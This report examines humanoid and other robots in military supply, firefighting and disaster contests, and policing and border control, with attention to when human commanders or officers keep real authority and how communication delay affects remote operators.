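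The table shows the status of the main sustainment jobs for humanoids. "Tested" means someone has tried the job in the field, "demonstrated" means a developer has shown the action in an easier setting, and "proposed" means the job is still a plan.

| Job | Status for humanoids | Basis | The choice that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply pickup | Tested, according to the company | Foundation's demonstration in Ukraine | Whether to continue when the route becomes unsafe |
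| Loading cargo | Demonstrated | A Foundation photograph of a robot packing boxes | Where to put the weight, and who is standing nearby |
| Reloading a weapon | Proposed | Fedorov's plan | Who aims and fires it |
| Casualty recovery | Proposed | Fedorov's plan for robots in general | Whom to take first, and whether to move them at all |
| Aircraft maintenance | Proposed | The US Army competition's maintenance task and Foundation's research on inspection | Whether the aircraft is fit to fly |

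When a robot carries supplies, the main risk is losing the load. If it falls into a ditch with 20 kilograms of tinned food, the platoon goes hungry that evening and the army loses an expensive machine. The software can therefore make most decisions, including which path to take, how fast to walk and when to turn back. A commander still has to decide what the robot may carry and how close it may come to the people it supplies. Losing medicine or ammunition could lead to deaths, and an enemy could use captured ammunition.

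Mistakes in loading also do little harm if nobody is in the way. The photograph of the packing robot in *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* is weak evidence of what the robot can do, because it cannot show the robot's speed or whether a person was steering it. But packing boxes is close to the factory and warehouse work for which companies already build humanoids, so armies may be able to buy this skill instead of paying to develop it. Unloading a vehicle into a narrow trench, in the dark and on a slope, is a harder military task.

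The argument that a supply robot risks only its cargo does not hold when the cargo is a wounded soldier. Ground vehicles already evacuate the wounded, but somebody usually has to get the injured soldier onto the vehicle, and that person is exposed to the same drones. A humanoid that could lift a soldier could take that person's place. The Phantom MK-1 cannot lift a soldier, because its payload is 20 kilograms and an adult weighs several times that. The 91 kilograms claimed for the new model would be enough for many soldiers, but not for a heavy one in body armour.

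Evacuating a casualty takes careful handling and judgment as well as strength. A limp body shifts as it comes off the ground, and a rough grip can reopen a wound or damage an injured spine. If two people are hurt, somebody has to choose who goes first. A medic watching through the robot's cameras could make that choice and talk to the casualties while the robot handles balance and grip. If nobody else can come until nightfall, a clumsy rescue may still be better than none, though a wounded soldier who is conscious may also have a preference.

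An aircraft hangar suits today's humanoids far better than a trench does because it has a flat floor, good light and mains electricity. Parts of aircraft maintenance also suit the human shape, such as climbing a ladder or reaching into a bay sized for a mechanic's arm. Maintenance was on the US Army competition's list of tasks, and The Next Web reports that Foundation's government research covers inspection. Neither account shows a humanoid servicing a military aircraft.

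Errors in aircraft maintenance can be harder to notice than a crate that a robot failed to pick up. If a robot misses a crack in a turbine blade, the record will still show a completed inspection, and the error can stay hidden until the aircraft is in the air. Robots could reasonably begin with fetching tools, holding panels and taking photographs, which a mechanic can check on the spot. A mechanic should still decide whether the aircraft flies, and should look at the part as well as the robot's report before signing for it.

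## Firefighting and disaster response

Outside the armed forces, fire and disaster work is the strongest case for a humanoid robot. Valves, ladders, hatches and extinguishers are made for human hands, and a fire service cannot replace this equipment before it answers a call. The main danger is to the responder, and the robot goes in to help people, not to detain or fight them. The US Army also listed firefighting among its tasks for humanoids.

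The case is even stronger on ships. Defense One's *The Navy Has a Fire Fighting Robot* (2015) notes that a fire at sea is far from outside help and often starts in an enclosed space that soon fills with smoke or fumes. Steep ladders and raised door sills also make it hard for a wheeled vehicle to move around.

### A robot on a burning ship

In 2011 the US Office of Naval Research began work on the Shipboard Autonomous Firefighting Robot, or SAFFiR. Engineers at Virginia Tech built the two-legged robot, which stood 1.78 metres tall and weighed 65 kilograms. Infrared cameras and a rotating laser helped it find its way through dense smoke. The Office of Naval Research's *Making Sailors 'SAFFiR'* (2015) describes three days of experiments in November 2014 aboard the decommissioned USS Shadwell. The robot walked across uneven floors, identified overheated equipment with a thermal camera and put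 out a small fire with a hose.

Researchers at a computer console gave the robot instructions while it did this, and according to a Navy photo caption carried by gCaptain, a cable connected it to a power source. Brian Lattimer of Virginia Tech said the robot could do tasks autonomously with a human "in the loop" to intervene, though the stricter term for that role is "on the loop".

The Navy intended even a more intelligent successor to take orders from sailors and "fire bosses" working at a distance. The tests on the Shadwell did not try out this plan for keeping people in command of the mission, because the researchers gave the orders themselves.

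### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched its Robotics Challenge in response to the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where radiation made rescue and repair work dangerous for people. Pellerin (2015), in *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*, describes the last stage, held in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Each of the 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, with the robot running on its own power:

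- drive a vehicle
- get out of it
- open a door and go through
- turn a valve
- cut a hole in a wall with a power tool
- do a surprise task, which for the winner meant moving a plug from one socket to another
- get past rubble
- climb stairs

DARPA also degraded the link between the robots and their operators to imitate conditions in a real disaster. An operator with a poor connection cannot control every movement, so the teams had to give some of the work to software. For example, when the winning robot cut the wall, its operators marked where the hole should go. The robot then pressed the tool against the wall with a steady force and moved it in a circle by itself.

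That robot was DRC-HUBO, from the South Korean university KAIST. It finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds and won $2 million. The next two robots also completed all eight tasks but took longer. One of them, Running Man, came from IHMC, the laboratory that later built Alex.

Many of the other robots fell. IEEE Spectrum reports that they lost their balance while opening the door or using the drill, and that only one robot, Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP, got up again after a fall. CHIMP had tank-like tracks as well as legs. DRC-HUBO, the best robot in the contest, had motorised wheels in its knees. It knelt to roll through the door, up to the valve and through the rubble, and stood up for the plug and the stairs. Jun Ho Oh, the team's leader, said that on two legs a single thing going wrong could be catastrophic.

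The teams had improved quickly. Robohub reports that only three of 16 teams earned more than half the points at the trials in December 2013, compared with ten of 23 at the finals, where the rules were harder. But DARPA had reduced both the number and the difficulty of the tasks shortly before the finals, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), a paper about Momaro, the University of Bonn's wheeled entry. Oh, whose team had practised on rougher ground, also called the course too easy.

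### What has changed since 2015

Falling remained a problem for years. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports 33 timed attempts at a bomb-disposal exercise, with the surroundings kept the same each time. The robot succeeded in 19 attempts and fell in 10. In the other four, its legs reached a position from which it could not continue.

Humanoid robots now move far better. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the best time for 100 metres dropped from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 8.64 in 2026, according to *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes a trained network that softens a robot's fall and then stands it up again. The researchers compared it with other recovery software on mats, some of them covered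 with slippery plastic sheets. This progress is useful, but tests on mats don't reproduce the heat or collapsing floors of a burning building.

It is harder to tell how much humanoids have improved at disaster work. NIST, the US standards agency, designed the tests for the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Its proposal *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* (2026) calls that challenge the last rigorous comparison of humanoids. The best recent evidence comes from a contest with different tasks and rules.

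### The Beijing firefighting event

The 2026 Games included a firefighting event at a working fire brigade's site in Beijing. Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026) describes the first day, 16 August. Each robot had 30 minutes for a three-stage mission.

1. It had to find two mock hazardous substances, placed at random, and send pictures so that the judges could see which types they were.
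2. It had to find three open valves of different types and close them.
3. It had to locate a fire, find an extinguisher and spray until the fire was out.

Beijing Daily's *机器人关阀门扑明火* (2026) describes the course as a maze of white panels, just above waist height, with a heap of bricks and timber inside. Labelled cardboard boxes represented the hazardous substances. A robot lost points for hitting a panel or leaving the course, and could not start a stage until the judges had passed the previous one. When a robot reached the firefighting stage, firefighters lit a real fire in a barrel.

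Of the 23 teams that entered, 12 competed on the first day, and three of those finished. The other 11 had yet to run. Beijing Daily covered both days and reports that few robots put out the fire, but it gives no total.

The robots could have passed each stage more often than not and still succeeded only one time in four. A robot that passed each stage 63 percent of the time would complete all three in about a quarter of its attempts (0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.25). Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, told Xinhua, in *China Focus* (2026), that the industry's breakthrough will come when a robot in an unfamiliar place can do about 80 percent of everyday tasks on request. If that meant an 80 percent chance at each stage, the robot would still fail this mission about half the time.

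Most robots handled the boxes with little trouble but had much more difficulty with the valves and the extinguisher. One robot crouched beside the extinguisher, failed several times to grip its handle and then knocked it over, which ended the robot's run. Rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision, and sunlight and flames made it harder for people in virtual-reality headsets to steer the robots. A robot from the Tiangong team completed one of the three stages.

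Global Times reports that one finisher, a robot from the company UniX AI, was slow compared with human firefighters, and that its hand needed two attempts to line up with its target when it used the extinguisher. However, this robot did not win the gold medal, and the newspaper gives no times to show how much slower it was.

### How the winner was controlled

The gold medal went to the G2, a robot made by the Shanghai company AgiBot. The extinguisher weighed 4.5 to 5 kilograms, which AgiBot said was more than most humanoid grippers could hold. To carry it, the company's engineers fitted a hook to the robot's wrist and a tilted bucket to its chassis, according to Securities Times' *第二届世界人形机器人运动会举行* (2026). The robot hooked the extinguisher, dropped it into the bucket and steadied it with the other arm.

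AGIBOT's own announcement, *智元首次出戰世界人形機械人運動會* (2026), stresses that its robots were production models, not machines developed for the Games. A production model can still be fitted with a hook, but the hook matters to the argument for humanoids, which is that a fire service should benefit from a robot that can pick up the equipment already on the wall. The G2 won by using a hook instead of a grip, and DRC-HUBO won in 2015 by using wheels instead of walking, so in both cases the engineers gave up the human design where it was least reliable.

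A person also steered the G2, wearing a virtual-reality headset while software translated the operator's movements into movements of the robot's whole body. Staff at the site told Beijing Daily that teams could choose autonomy or remote control, but remote control could earn at most half the marks for each task. Xinhua reports the same weighting for all the Games' workplace events.

The G2's victory also suggests that no robot completed the mission autonomously. The event was worth 300 points, but a robot that a person steered throughout could earn no more than 150. A robot that completed all three stages by itself would very probably have scored more, unless it lost half its points in penalties. The inference is weaker if the G2 did some stages without its operator, which Securities Times does not rule out.

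AgiBot told Securities Times that nobody had shown the teams the course beforehand, which was a good reason to use an operator. The same model of robot won the library event autonomously, but the team had made a precise map in advance and marked the key positions on it. The G2 also won a separate emergency event, in which it cleared obstacles from an office area, opened a window and set up a cordon. *金牌奖牌双第一* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, calls its strategy fully autonomous. Software can therefore already do some emergency tasks without an operator, at least in a contest.

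The organisers disagree somewhat about what such results prove. Liu Weiliang, a Beijing city official, told Xinhua that every completed task was in effect a real-world trial and need not be recreated elsewhere. Zhao Weidong of the organising committee told Global Times that many of the simulations might still be at an early stage. Zhao's view is easier to defend, because neither Global Times nor Beijing Daily mentions thick smoke, stairs or a deliberately poor radio link, which would affect a steered robot far more than an autonomous one.

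| | DARPA finals, 2015 | Beijing event, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Eight tasks in an hour | Three tasks in 30 minutes |
| Control | Remote operators and software, over a degraded link | Autonomous, or remote for at most half marks |
| Fire | None | Real, in a barrel |
| Completed everything | The top three of 23 teams | Three of 12 on the first day |
| Winner's workaround | Wheels in the knees | A hook on the wrist |

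### Autonomous success on an obstacle course

Claims of full autonomy usually come from courses that test movement. Van der Hoeven reports in *Tien Kung 3.0 Wins Robot Warrior Challenge with Fully Autonomous Run* that Tien Kung 3.0, a full-size humanoid, won a contest in Beijing's Yizhuang district without human help. It got past swinging pendulums, crossed unstable ground and cleared obstacles on a course meant to imitate earthquake debris. Other entrants needed manual assistance or followed preset routes. The report relies on the account of the robot's maker, the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics (X-Humanoid), and describes no independent check.

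The claim is plausible, given how much humanoids have improved at moving. But the Tiangong team, which completed one of the three firefighting stages, came from the same centre (Tien Kung is another spelling of Tiangong). The team probably used a different robot, since Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) says the centre was entering TianYi 2.0, a wheeled model, in all the workplace events. Both robots run on the centre's own software platform. Whichever robot the team used, crossing rubble does not require recognising a valve or working a fire extinguisher, so success at that is weak evidence that a robot can do these other tasks.

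China is going ahead before these problems are solved. Tian, in *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry* (2026), describes a national programme that covers disaster relief, factories and hospitals, and aims to deploy 10,000 robots by the end of 2026. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026) advises fire services to ask suppliers what happens after a failed attempt.

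### What the incident commander has to decide

In Beijing, the organisers made the hard decisions before the robots started. Any open valve had to be closed, the fire was in a barrel, and nobody needed rescuing. At a real fire, such decisions belong to the incident commander, the officer in charge of the whole response.

A robot sent to close a valve or switch off fans or power should find the control, report its position and wait for the commander's order. In a chemical plant, one open valve may be feeding the fire while another supplies the water that keeps a tank cool. Stopping a building's fans can keep smoke from spreading to other floors, but it can also cut off clean air to people sheltering on one of them. Switching off the electricity protects crews from live cables but may trap someone in a lift. The robot can see only one room, whereas the commander may have reports from every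 floor and a building engineer to consult. The commander could approve minor cases beforehand, such as shutting off the gas to a single kitchen.

Software can also determine when the job is finished. UniX AI's engineers programmed the robot to make up to three attempts with the extinguisher, but to stop after the first if it detected white smoke. That rule is reasonable for a barrel fire with firefighters standing beside it. In a building, however, the commander may send crews elsewhere after a report that the fire is out, and the fire can flare up again.

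A commander who expects a roof to collapse has to call people out but can leave a robot inside to keep searching, which is one of the best reasons to own one. The commander still has to decide when to abandon the search, and that depends on how far to trust a report that a room is empty. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone is in the room, and the robot detects a person 90 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm, an "empty" report lowers the chance that someone is inside to about 2 percent (0.02 ÷ 0.82). If smoke reduces the robot's detection rate to 50 percent, the chance falls only to 11 percent (0.10 ÷ 0.90). The commander might end the search at 2 percent but send the robot back at 11 percent, so the robot's report should include how well it could see.

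### Two casualties and one robot

Imagine that a robot enters a smoke-filled workshop and finds two people. A woman with a broken leg is calling out near the door. A man lies unconscious at the far end. The robot can drag one of them out, and the fire will probably reach the room before it can return. These invented figures give each person's chance of survival:

| | Robot takes the woman | Robot takes the man |
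|---|---|---|
| Woman survives | 95% | 60% |
| Man survives | 5% | 45% |
| Expected survivors | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The woman still has a fairly good chance of surviving if the robot leaves her, because she may be able to crawl. On these figures, taking the man saves slightly more people on average. But if his chance of surviving the rescue were 35 percent instead of 45, the expected number of survivors would fall to 0.95 and the answer would reverse. A robot probably could not estimate that chance so precisely through smoke.

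Even with better estimates, people could disagree about whom the robot should rescue. Some might choose the man because he is in greater danger, while others might choose the woman because she is almost certain to live if the robot takes her and he will probably die anyway. A programmer who sends the robot to the nearest casualty is choosing the woman, because she is closer.

The commander may know something that changes the answer. Suppose a crew is already raising a ladder to the window nearest the woman, which increases her chance of surviving without the robot to 90 percent. Taking the man would then give 1.35 expected survivors, compared with 1.00 for taking the woman. The robot could not detect the ladder from inside the workshop, so it would need a link to the crews' radio reports and software that could use them.

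A firefighter who found the same two people would probably have to choose on the spot, like the corporal in the shelled house. But the robot's cameras and microphone let the commander take part in the decision and ask the woman whether she can move. The robot can also report what the commander cannot know from outside, such as how hot the room is and whether it has a firm grip on the man.

Smoke may kill both people while the robot waits for the commander's answer. The robot should start whatever helps in either case, such as moving a fallen shelf that blocks the way out, while it sends the pictures and a recommendation. The fire service should also decide beforehand whom the robot takes if no answer arrives within, say, 20 seconds. That rule may turn out badly in a particular fire, but senior officers will at least have debated it.

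Current humanoids would struggle to carry out either choice, because an adult weighs about 15 times as much as the extinguisher that AgiBot's engineers had to lift with a hook. A robot that can't move either person could still bring the woman a breathing mask, show the crew where the man is lying and close the workshop door against the fire.

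## Policing and border control

Police and border officers often meet people who have not asked for help and may want to be left alone, unlike people trapped by a fire, who usually want the responder to reach them. The people these officers meet are members of the public, with rights against the state that sends the robot.

Police also work under stricter limits on force than an army at war. An army may attack enemy fighters because they are fighters, while a police officer normally needs a reason to use force that concerns the particular person. The United Nations' 1990 principles on police use of force tell officers to try non-violent means first, and allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A military sentry at a forward post may have good reason to treat a stranger as a possible attacker, but nearly all strangers at a border crossing are harmless.

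### Robots for a Chinese border region

In November 2025 UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, announced a contract worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) in Fangchenggang, a city in Guangxi on the border with Vietnam. The Star's *Humanoid robots to guide crowds at border crossings* (2025) identifies the customer as a humanoid testing centre near the border, which would try the robots in roles including border management, logistics and factory patrols. KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* (2025) describes the contract as covering a data collection and testing centre and an education project. Many reports, however, presented it as an order of robots for border crossings.

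ForkLog, citing the South China Morning Post, lists the planned border tasks as guiding travellers, managing crowds, patrolling and carrying out inspections. Halk TV's *Çin sınırını koruyacak insansı robotlar yola çıktı* adds watching closed exits and looking for crowd movements that might need an officer. (Halk TV also puts UBTech's orders for 2025 at $157 billion, about a thousand times too high, so its details need care.)

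Chip.pl's *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych. Czy Walker S2 zrewolucjonizuje odprawy?* (2026) claims that UBTech's first Walker S2 robots are already working at a Chinese border crossing. According to the article, they direct passengers to queues, compare container codes with customs records and send the results to officers for review. If this is accurate, the robots operate under supervised autonomy, and people make the important decisions.

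In Xinhua's photographs of 17 October 2026, staff at the Fangchenggang centre use humanoids to collect training data. At the education site next to it, robots dance, carry objects and change their own batteries for visitors. The captions mention no checkpoint. Photographs of one site cannot rule out a trial at another, but for now there is good evidence of the purchase but not of robots working at the crossing. UBTech said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*.

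### Police robots on Chinese streets

The best-documented police robots are 15 machines that have worked at intersections in Hangzhou since May 2026. The model, the T2 from SUPCON Information, has a humanoid upper body on wheels, stands 1.88 metres tall and weighs 98 kilograms. It makes traffic-police gestures in time with the lights, answers questions, and warns people who ride without a helmet or cross on red. According to the company, as reported by Reuters in AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), the robots move between set positions without remote control from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., while police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

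SUPCON says the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and reduced monthly cases of riding without a helmet and of vehicles crossing stop lines by over 40 percent. Reuters could not verify these figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to its questions. The company also claims that the robots recognise violations with more than 95 percent accuracy. If 5 percent of the 170,000 warnings were mistaken, the robots would have wrongly reprimanded about 8,500 people, which is tolerable when the only consequence is an unwelcome reminder.

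Kurir's *Ne pišu kazne i ne hapse, ali sve vide* (2026) reports that the T2 gives at least three spoken warnings and then sends a record of the incident to a police centre, where an officer decides what to do. Popa's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026) points out that this arrangement fits Chinese policing law, which gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment.

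Two-legged robots are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, DEEP Robotics tried its DR02 humanoid at busy Hangzhou intersections, where the robot used speech and gestures to remind cyclists and pedestrians of the rules. InternetUA calls the deployment an experiment and reports no results. In Shenzhen, the PM01 humanoid walked ahead of two police officers in a tourist area. BGR's *Terrifying Humanoid Robots Are Now Patrolling The Streets Of China* describes this as a first trial.

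NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026) reports that Bantian, a district of Shenzhen, has opened a robotic police station with humanoids, robot dogs and drones. The claim that these machines patrol autonomously and detect suspicious behaviour comes from a social media post reproduced in the article. The video of robots walking beside officers is better evidence, but it cannot show who was controlling the robots.

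### What companies showed in Beijing

Several security machines at the World Robot Conference in August 2026 resembled police more in appearance than in what they did. Kyunghyang Shinmun's report from the conference floor (2026) describes Leo-2, a 1.8-metre robot in a blue uniform and a police-style cap, which performed set hand signals on a four-wheeled cart. Its maker offers it for patrols and guidance at schools, public offices and parks. Global Times' *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026) describes a wall of screens at another stand showing what it calls live feeds of robots at work, including one in a traffic-police uniform.

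The company NEXWISE fitted a robot dog with a net launcher for restraining suspects from five to ten metres away, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026). The dog identifies the target, a person controls the launcher remotely, and security staff deal with whoever is caught. The company says the net restrains people safely, but someone caught while running could fall hard, and the article mentions no injury tests.

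The OECD catalogue entry *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) mentions humanoids for riot control at the same conference. However, the entry is marked as AI-generated, and its explanation of the hazard describes a shop robot that reacted aggressively to a push, so it is not good evidence that anyone displayed a riot-control humanoid.

### The proposal for the US border

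Foundation, the company that sent two Phantom robots to Ukraine, wants to put them on the US border with Mexico. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, described the plan to Fox News (Picasso, 2026, *Humanoid robots could patrol southern border, CEO pitches*). The robots would patrol rough ground by themselves, distinguish people from other objects and alert officers to suspicious activity. Pathak said the company had demonstrated its technology to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and had begun negotiating contracts with national security bodies. According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* (2026), the department replied that it had no agreement, pilot or active prime contract with Foundation. Both statements can be true, because a company can demonstrate its technology and begin negotiations before it has a contract.

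The weaknesses reported from Ukraine, such as poor weatherproofing, would also limit the current Phantom on the border. The robots now used in US border patrol have wheels, tracks or four legs, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*.

Under Foundation's plan, the robots would observe and officers would decide whether to intervene. But Origo's *Humanoid robotokkal őriztetnék az amerikai határt, már a tesztelést tervezik* (2026) reports that Pathak would be willing to arm the robots if the federal government asked.

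Singapore's plans have not yet been carried out, but they are broader and include prisons, where inmates cannot walk away from a robot. The country aims to have humanoids helping with dangerous police work and prison duties by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026).

### From giving directions to using force

The term "police robot" covers machines that only give spoken directions, machines that can physically restrain a person, and those in between. The table separates six steps, using a border crossing as the example.

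| Step | What the robot does | Where public power begins |
|---|---|---|
| Giving directions | Points a traveller to the right queue | When ignoring the advice carries a penalty |
| Observing | Films the hall | When the agency stores the film or uses it to follow one person |
| Identifying | Matches a face to a name | At the match, because officials can now treat this person differently |
| Ordering | Tells her to stand still | When a reasonable person would think she had to obey |
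| Detaining | Blocks her way out | When she is no longer free to leave |
| Using force | Pushes her or fires a net | At the latest when the push or the net reaches her |

The Hangzhou robots belong mainly to the first two steps, but parts of their work go further. A police officer's hand signal is an order to drivers. The robot's gestures add no new obligation as long as they match the traffic lights, which drivers already have to obey. If the gestures and lights conflicted, drivers would need to know which had legal force. The robot's spoken warnings are also more than advice once it sends a record to the police, because a cyclist who ignores them may have to answer to an officer.

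A robot's appearance and location can affect whether people take its words as a direction or an order. "Please wait here" is a direction when a waist-high robot says it in a shopping centre, but most travellers would take it as an order from a uniformed robot as tall as a man beside a passport desk. Agencies that dress a robot as an officer to win cooperation therefore make its requests harder to refuse, even if nobody gave it the power to command.

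### A robot blocks a traveller

Suppose a woman has shown her passport at a land crossing and is walking towards the exit. A humanoid robot matches her face to someone on a watch list, steps in front of her and asks her to wait for an officer. The only officer on duty is outside with a lorry and comes back 12 minutes later. He sees that the match is wrong, apologises and lets her go.

The agency could say that an officer remained in charge throughout, because the robot only asked the woman to wait and a person made the final decision. That is right only if no stop had occurred before the officer returned.

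American law would not govern a crossing in Guangxi, but the Supreme Court has a useful test, which is whether a reasonable person would have felt free to leave. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), it held that police had seized a driver who crashed into a lorry they had parked across the road. The Court reasoned that, although no officer touched him, the authorities had ended his freedom of movement by a means they had put there for that purpose. By that reasoning, the woman's stop began when she halted in front of the robot and lasted 12 minutes.

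If she had ignored the robot and walked round it, there would probably have been no stop, because under *California v. Hodari D.* (1991) an order that someone disobeys is not yet a seizure. If the robot had broken down in the doorway, the obstruction would have been an accident and nobody would have detained her. The hardest case is a robot whose trained network learned to stand in people's way without anyone intending it. The agency could then argue that it had not chosen to stop her, although leaving the robot at the exit after the first complaint would weaken that argument.

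Border officers have wide powers to hold travellers for routine inspection, often without any suspicion, so a stop can be lawful and she might lose in court. But the agency would have to defend the stop as its own act, and could not treat the 12 minutes as time before anything official happened.

The robot did not make the stop in any sense that matters to the woman, because it holds no office and cannot answer for what it did. The officer did not know about the stop at first. The agency is best seen as having made the stop when one of its officials approved the rule to block flagged travellers. If the supplier switched that behaviour on without telling anyone, the agency had lost control of a public power before the woman arrived. The officer became responsible for the stop once he knew about it, and would have been to blame if he had delayed dealing with it.

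The officer controlled how the stop ended, but not whether it happened. He could release the traveller, but she had still lost 12 minutes and might have missed her coach. At a crossing with 10,000 travellers a day, software that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would cause ten such stops a day.

Putting a machine in someone's path is not always a new kind of power. Automatic passport gates already stay closed when a face does not match, and nobody says that the gate has arrested the traveller, who can usually step back and go to a staffed desk. The robot, however, approached a woman who had already passed inspection and left her with no other way out. Its human shape is not the problem, since a gate that locked behind her would be just as serious.

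The human shape does matter if the woman tries to push past the robot. A humanoid has to resist a push to stay upright, and Foundation showed the BBC its Phantom doing so, according to Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*. To the woman, this could feel like being shoved back. The balance software would have turned a detention into a use of force without anyone deciding to use force.

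The agency has simple ways to make its claim true. The robot could send the officer an alert and leave the exit clear, though a wanted person may occasionally get away. Or it could have an officer at another desk compare the two faces before it moves. If the agency insists on automatic blocking, the robot should release the traveller if nobody confirms the match within a short time, such as 30 seconds. The robot would still stop the traveller briefly, but a person would have chosen how long the stop could last.

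### Dallas and San Francisco

The best-known police killing with a robot involved no autonomy. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas, Texas, killed five police officers and held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation and gunfire, police attached about a pound (450 grams) of explosive to the arm of a wheeled bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and detonated the charge. It was the first known case of American police using a robot to kill someone.

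The Dallas police chief, David Brown, said that he saw "no other option but to use our bomb robot". The gunman had threatened to kill more officers, and he could have shot at any who approached. Critics replied that the gunman was cornered, and that police might have used the robot to gain time rather than to kill him sooner. A grand jury declined to charge the officers. People made every decision, so the dispute was over whether lethal force was a last resort when no officer had to face the gunman.

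Congress did not pass a national law on armed police robots after the killing, which left the question to states and cities. A 2021 California law required police to get their elected local government's approval for a written policy on military equipment, including some robots. When San Francisco prepared its policy in 2022, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors proposed a sentence forbidding police to use robots to apply force against any person. The police replaced it with one that allowed officers to use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would work.

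The board approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November, after adding a condition that only a few senior officers could authorise lethal use. The police said they had no plan to fit robots with guns but might use them to carry explosives. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later, temporarily banned lethal use and sent the question back to a committee.

Both versions of the policy kept people in charge. The supervisors were deciding what kinds of force those people should have available, and promising that an officer will press the button does not settle that question. San Francisco's police already owned the robots, so rules on buying them could not fully control their use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* argues for the same reason that border agencies need rules on how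 they use robots as well as on what they buy. An agency can arm a robot after buying it, and even an unarmed robot can hurt someone with a limb.

### The case for police robots and the objections

The agencies' reasons for using robots are mostly practical. Chinese authorities want robots to take over repetitive work so that officers have time for urgent cases. Standing at a hot, crowded junction is tiring, and Cao Hui of SUPCON says the T2 can work steadily for long periods. He also wants people to get a timely reminder instead of a later punishment, which would benefit a cyclist who forgot her helmet. Pathak's main argument for using robots at the US border is that officers could stay somewhere safe while the robots keep watch. A robot could also carry a telephone to an armed man so that officers could talk to him from a distance.

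Civil-liberties groups worry about what enforcement agencies will do with more equipment. In August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement published a notice saying it was considering buying robot dogs. *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that such groups were already concerned about the agency's funding while it faced questions over its use of force. The notice does not guarantee a purchase, but *Department of Homeland Security to use robot dogs in raids* (Morris, 2024) reports that the department had earlier developed a four-legged robot called NEO for use in raids. The department could therefore realistically use any humanoid it buys for enforcement.

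Surveillance is the most common objection, but it is not the strongest one at a crossing already full of cameras. A robot adds little to what the agency can see there, and travellers can at least tell that it is present. It adds much more on a footpath or in a market where nobody was filming before. In *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, Cheung (2025) notes that China's national committee on humanoid standards includes SenseTime, a company under US sanctions over facial recognition, and warns that exported robots could carry Chinese assumptions about surveillance. SenseTime's membership is weak evidence of what the committee's standards will require, and buyers can also impose their own conditions. An executive at the Chinese robot maker AiMOGA told Reuters that police robots sold abroad would have to comply with local data-protection rules.

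The stronger objection is that a robot may not understand a person's circumstances, or may lack permission to make an exception for them. A traveller can tell an officer that her child is waiting outside or that she needs her medicine, and the officer can let her through. She also needs to know whom to complain to if a robot makes a mistake. Sözcü's *40 milyon doları ülke sınırına yatırdılar* reports that Chinese customs has yet to settle who is legally responsible for a robot's mistake at passport control. Until an agency settles this, it has good reason to limit its robots to giving directions and general observation, and to leave identifying people, stopping them and giving them orders to its officers.

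## When the link fails or the operator is overloaded

The border officer who was outside while a robot stopped a traveller had formal authority over the stop but no effective authority. An operator watching a screen can be in the same position if the picture arrives late, an enemy jams the radio or another robot needs attention at the same time.

### What delay does to an operator

The radio causes only part of the delay in remote control. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) traces the whole loop, in which the command travels to the robot, software converts it into joint movements, the limbs respond, and the camera's picture travels back. The operator therefore sees where the robot was a moment ago. Operators tend to overshoot and correct, or to move a little and wait.

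*ExtremControl* (2026) estimates the delay in ten existing systems for steering humanoids at 178 to more than 700 milliseconds, based on comparing the operator's movements with the robot's in published videos. The researchers also built a system with a delay of about 50 milliseconds. When they raised the delay to 200 milliseconds, the robot returned 20 percent of ping-pong balls instead of 80, and took 10.1 seconds to stack cubes instead of 7.6. They ran only ten trials of each task, but the difference between the tasks makes sense because a cube stays where it is while the operator waits. The same delay would probably matter more when a robot has to catch a wounded man slipping off its arms than when it has to close a valve.

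Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated wheeled robot with a joystick. Speed and accuracy first fell measurably when the delay was between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain recordings showed signs of a heavier mental load at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, so the operators were probably working harder before their driving got worse. The researchers suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because the brain signals changed little beyond that point. This is a weak basis for a safety limit, because ten people are too few to rule out a further effect and their driving had already worsened at shorter delays.

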